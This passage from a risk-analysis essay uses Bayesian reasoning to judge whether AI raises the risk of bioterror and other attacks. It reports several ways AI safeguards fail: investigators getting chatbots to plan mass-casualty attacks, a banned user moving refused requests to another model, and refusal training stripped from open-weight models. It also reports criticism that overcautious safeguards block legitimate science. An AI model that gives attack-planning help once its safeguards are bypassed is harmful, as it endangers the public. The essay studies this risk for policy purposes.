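| Severity of small events | An attack that does more harm than the attacker could have done without AI, or any successful use of a contagious agent | More plots that involve AI, but with the usual weapons and the usual number of deaths |
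| Uplift trials | People complete laboratory work much more often with current AI than without it | No gain in a trial large enough to detect one |
| Performance of safeguards | Testers with ordinary skills get dangerous help from the most capable models | Expert testers fail after a long effort, on every model of similar ability |
| Lag before open-weight models match the best closed ones | The lag shrinks while closed models gain dangerous abilities | The lag grows, or developers invent safeguards that users cannot remove |

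Righetti's figures imply that people able to make a virus would make 0.0077 attempts a year without AI and 0.056 with it. If investigators detected every such attempt, about 48 years without one would favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. Getting the same evidence from the absence of epidemics would take about 270 years. One confirmed attempt would favour the higher figure by about 7 to 1, as strongly as an epidemic would, even if the police stopped the plot on its first day.

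The existing counts are harder to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude used the model for research that could support biological weapons. It does not claim that any of them meant harm. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scientists would want a good research assistant whether or not anyone was planning a weapon, so these cases barely change the estimated odds of an attack by a lone terrorist. The counts would be more useful as a baseline. If Anthropic repeated the search every year, a rising share of dangerous projects would be a warning.

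A fall in the misuse one company counts could be misleading, because people may have moved to another company's model. One operator in Anthropic's report returned within days of a ban and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused.

**Severity.** In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. In Yemen, a group that used Claude in place of software engineers test-fired a guided rocket, and Anthropic believes the test failed. Neither case shows that AI has made attacks deadlier, but a change in severity that might be hard to notice among small attacks could greatly increase the share of very large ones. In Clauset and Woodard's power law, about one in 2,600 attacks that kill ten or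 more people is on the scale of 11 September. If the exponent fell from 1.4 to 1.2, the share would be about one in 850.

A good uplift trial can lower a risk estimate more than a century of quiet years would. After the eight-week laboratory trial in 2025, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their median estimate of the 2028 epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Someone whose starting estimate of 0.3% was equivalent to having seen one event in 333 years would need another 167 quiet years to reach 0.2%. Someone who held the 0.3% more loosely, as equivalent to a tenth of an event in 33 years, would still need about 17.

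A result should change an estimate only if it is surprising. After seeing the 2025 outcome, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A result of 7% in 2026 should therefore not change their estimates. If half of the participants succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of the epidemic risk would be 1.3%.

Trials go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial, according to Righetti, who helped run it. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, he proposes a trial about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run trials, since that one took four people more than a year. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run. He also warns that a trial may understate what AI can do for a determined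 user. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the AI models could have used images to help find mistakes.

The comparison group matters too. Comparing a new model with existing ones, as Reflection did with Beam, is a sensible way to decide whether releasing one more model adds much danger. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over time. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10%, the final risk would be 2.6 times the original, and a small trial would probably detect none of the increases.

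*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November 2026 that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help planning such attacks from four leading chatbots. That should raise estimates of how often safeguards fail, though not necessarily of how useful the help is. There is also some evidence in the other direction: Anthropic's filters limited one researcher working on a dangerous virus to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.

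Anthropic's filters barely restrict research on toxins, because the same work can lead to medicines. The company concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect a user's intent, and that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) doubts that stronger chatbot safeguards would prevent biological threats as well as they might prevent cyberattacks, because the AI tools that matter most for biological design are not chatbots. Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering, adds that AI cannot give attackers the physical supplies they need to make a virus. If that is right, tests of whether suppliers check their customers are as informative as tests of chatbots.

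Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or ban people who misuse it, and users can often remove the model's training to refuse. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore a rough forecast of how soon abilities now behind safeguards will be available without them. In mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

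With the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubling every 5.7 months, a model ten months behind the best closed model can handle tasks 30% as long, and one four months behind can handle tasks 61% as long. The shorter lag should raise estimates of cyberattack risk, but it is weaker evidence about biology, which AISI did not test in this comparison.

### "Just you wait"

People who warn of a catastrophe can respond to every quiet year by saying that it is still coming. The science writer Michael Shermer made this complaint in *Just You Wait!* (2016), a reply to the existential risk writer Émile Torres, who then used the name Phil Torres. Torres had cited the 29.2% average from Lugar's survey, and the decade had ended without a nuclear attack. According to Shermer, Torres attributed this to luck. Shermer objected that if you "move the time horizon out far enough", disaster always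 looks inevitable. He instead credited intelligence agents with preventing attacks and leaders with reasoning their way out of the Cuban missile crisis.

Torres had some grounds for stressing luck. In The Humanist's *New Atheism, Meet Existential Risk Studies*, Torres pointed to the many accidents and miscalculations that nearly caused a nuclear war or a pandemic. But near misses by governments are weak evidence about terrorists, who, as far as anyone knows, have never come close to setting off a nuclear explosion.

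Shermer was right that the time horizon matters. At a constant rate of 0.15% a year, the chance of an epidemic attack passes 50% after about 460 years, so "it will happen eventually" is true of almost any danger and doesn't help estimate the risk over the next decade. But his explanation that agents prevented attacks doesn't help his case, because if the attacks they prevented were real, so was the danger. The quiet decade also needed little explanation, since a forecast of 29.2% gives a 71% chance that nothing will happen.

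Sceptics can be just as hard to refute. They can say that a failed plot shows terrorists are incompetent, that a bomber who used a chatbot could have found the same facts online, and that a company's warning is marketing. After Anthropic's report on biological misuse, The National (2026) quoted a user of X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. But someone who dismisses every unverified report should say what verified evidence would change their mind.

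Both sides can avoid the problem by stating in advance how likely they think particular events are by particular dates. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident must lower it, at least slightly, if the incident does not happen, because their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each.

The table shows how this might work for 2027. The numbers in its first row are invented, and the others come from Righetti's figures with and without AI, assuming that the police detect every capable attempt.

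| Event in 2027 | Probability if AI has opened the way to epidemic attacks | Probability if it has not | Evidence for danger if it happens | Evidence against danger if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new trial finds that AI raises novices' success by 15 percentage points or more | 40% | 5% | 8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Police confirm an attempt by someone able to make a virus | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
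| Someone causes an epidemic on purpose | 1.0% | 0.15% | 6.7 to 1 | 1.009 to 1 |

Someone who starts with even odds should be 89% confident of the danger after the trial result in the first row, and 39% confident if a trial takes place and finds less. Sceptics and people who warn of catastrophe both have to accept the figure that follows from the result, even when it goes against their view. As the last row shows, a year without an epidemic gives neither side a reason to concede anything, so arguments about quiet years don't settle the disagreement.

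The forecasters in the 2025 trial came close to this. Before they knew the results, the middle half of their estimates of the 2028 epidemic risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The range also narrowed considerably, though Parry and colleagues note that participants had also seen each other's forecasts by then.

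### Acting on a small probability

The right response to a possible catastrophe depends on how much harm it would do as well as how likely it is. Righetti estimates that the rise in annual probability from 0.15% to 1.0% would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. In most years nobody would die, so a government that based its spending on the previous year's deaths would usually spend nothing. Even if his estimate of the increase were ten times too high, preventing it would still be worth $10 billion a year. By the same valuation, a $1.9 million trial pays for itself if it saves about a quarter of one expected life.

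Four quiet years hardly change this calculation. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would have put the annual risk at 0.575%, and should now put it at 0.568%. A drop that small does not justify cancelling a measure that was worth its cost in 2022.

But the same reasoning can justify almost anything if it leaves out the harm a false alarm can do. That harm was large in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction to give to al-Qaeda. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members died, and Bergen adds in CTC Sentinel that the war damaged Americans' trust in their own government. The war was supposed to prevent an alliance between Saddam's regime and al-Qaeda, but it helped bring former officials of the regime together with al-Qaeda members in the group that later set off chlorine bombs.

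A policy that caused as many deaths would have to eliminate Righetti's entire AI-related increase for about 17 years to break even. If the true increase were a tenth of his estimate, it would take 170 years. The exact probability therefore matters much more for drastic measures than for those with few downsides. Kaelber makes a similar criticism of both sides of the debate over AI and biology, arguing that extreme alarm leads people to propose destabilising remedies such as bombing data centres, while dismissiveness leaves countries unprepared.

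Restrictions on AI also have drawbacks. Kaelber expects biological AI tools to produce cures before they cause harm, and Righetti warns in his post for METR that overcautious safeguards block legitimate scientific questions. This will do more harm as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

Decisions that are harder to reverse should require stronger evidence. Righetti suggests that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable with a closed model, because its developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem. Six months at an annual risk of 1.0% instead of 0.15% would add about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic attack. An open-weight model with the same effect would add about 8 points over ten years, and nobody could recall it. Developers therefore need stronger evidence of safety to publish a model's weights than to offer the model through a service they control.

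Some measures are worth taking even if fears of AI misuse prove unfounded. Kaelber argues that the main defence against AI-assisted biological attacks is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. Governments need that ability for natural outbreaks anyway.
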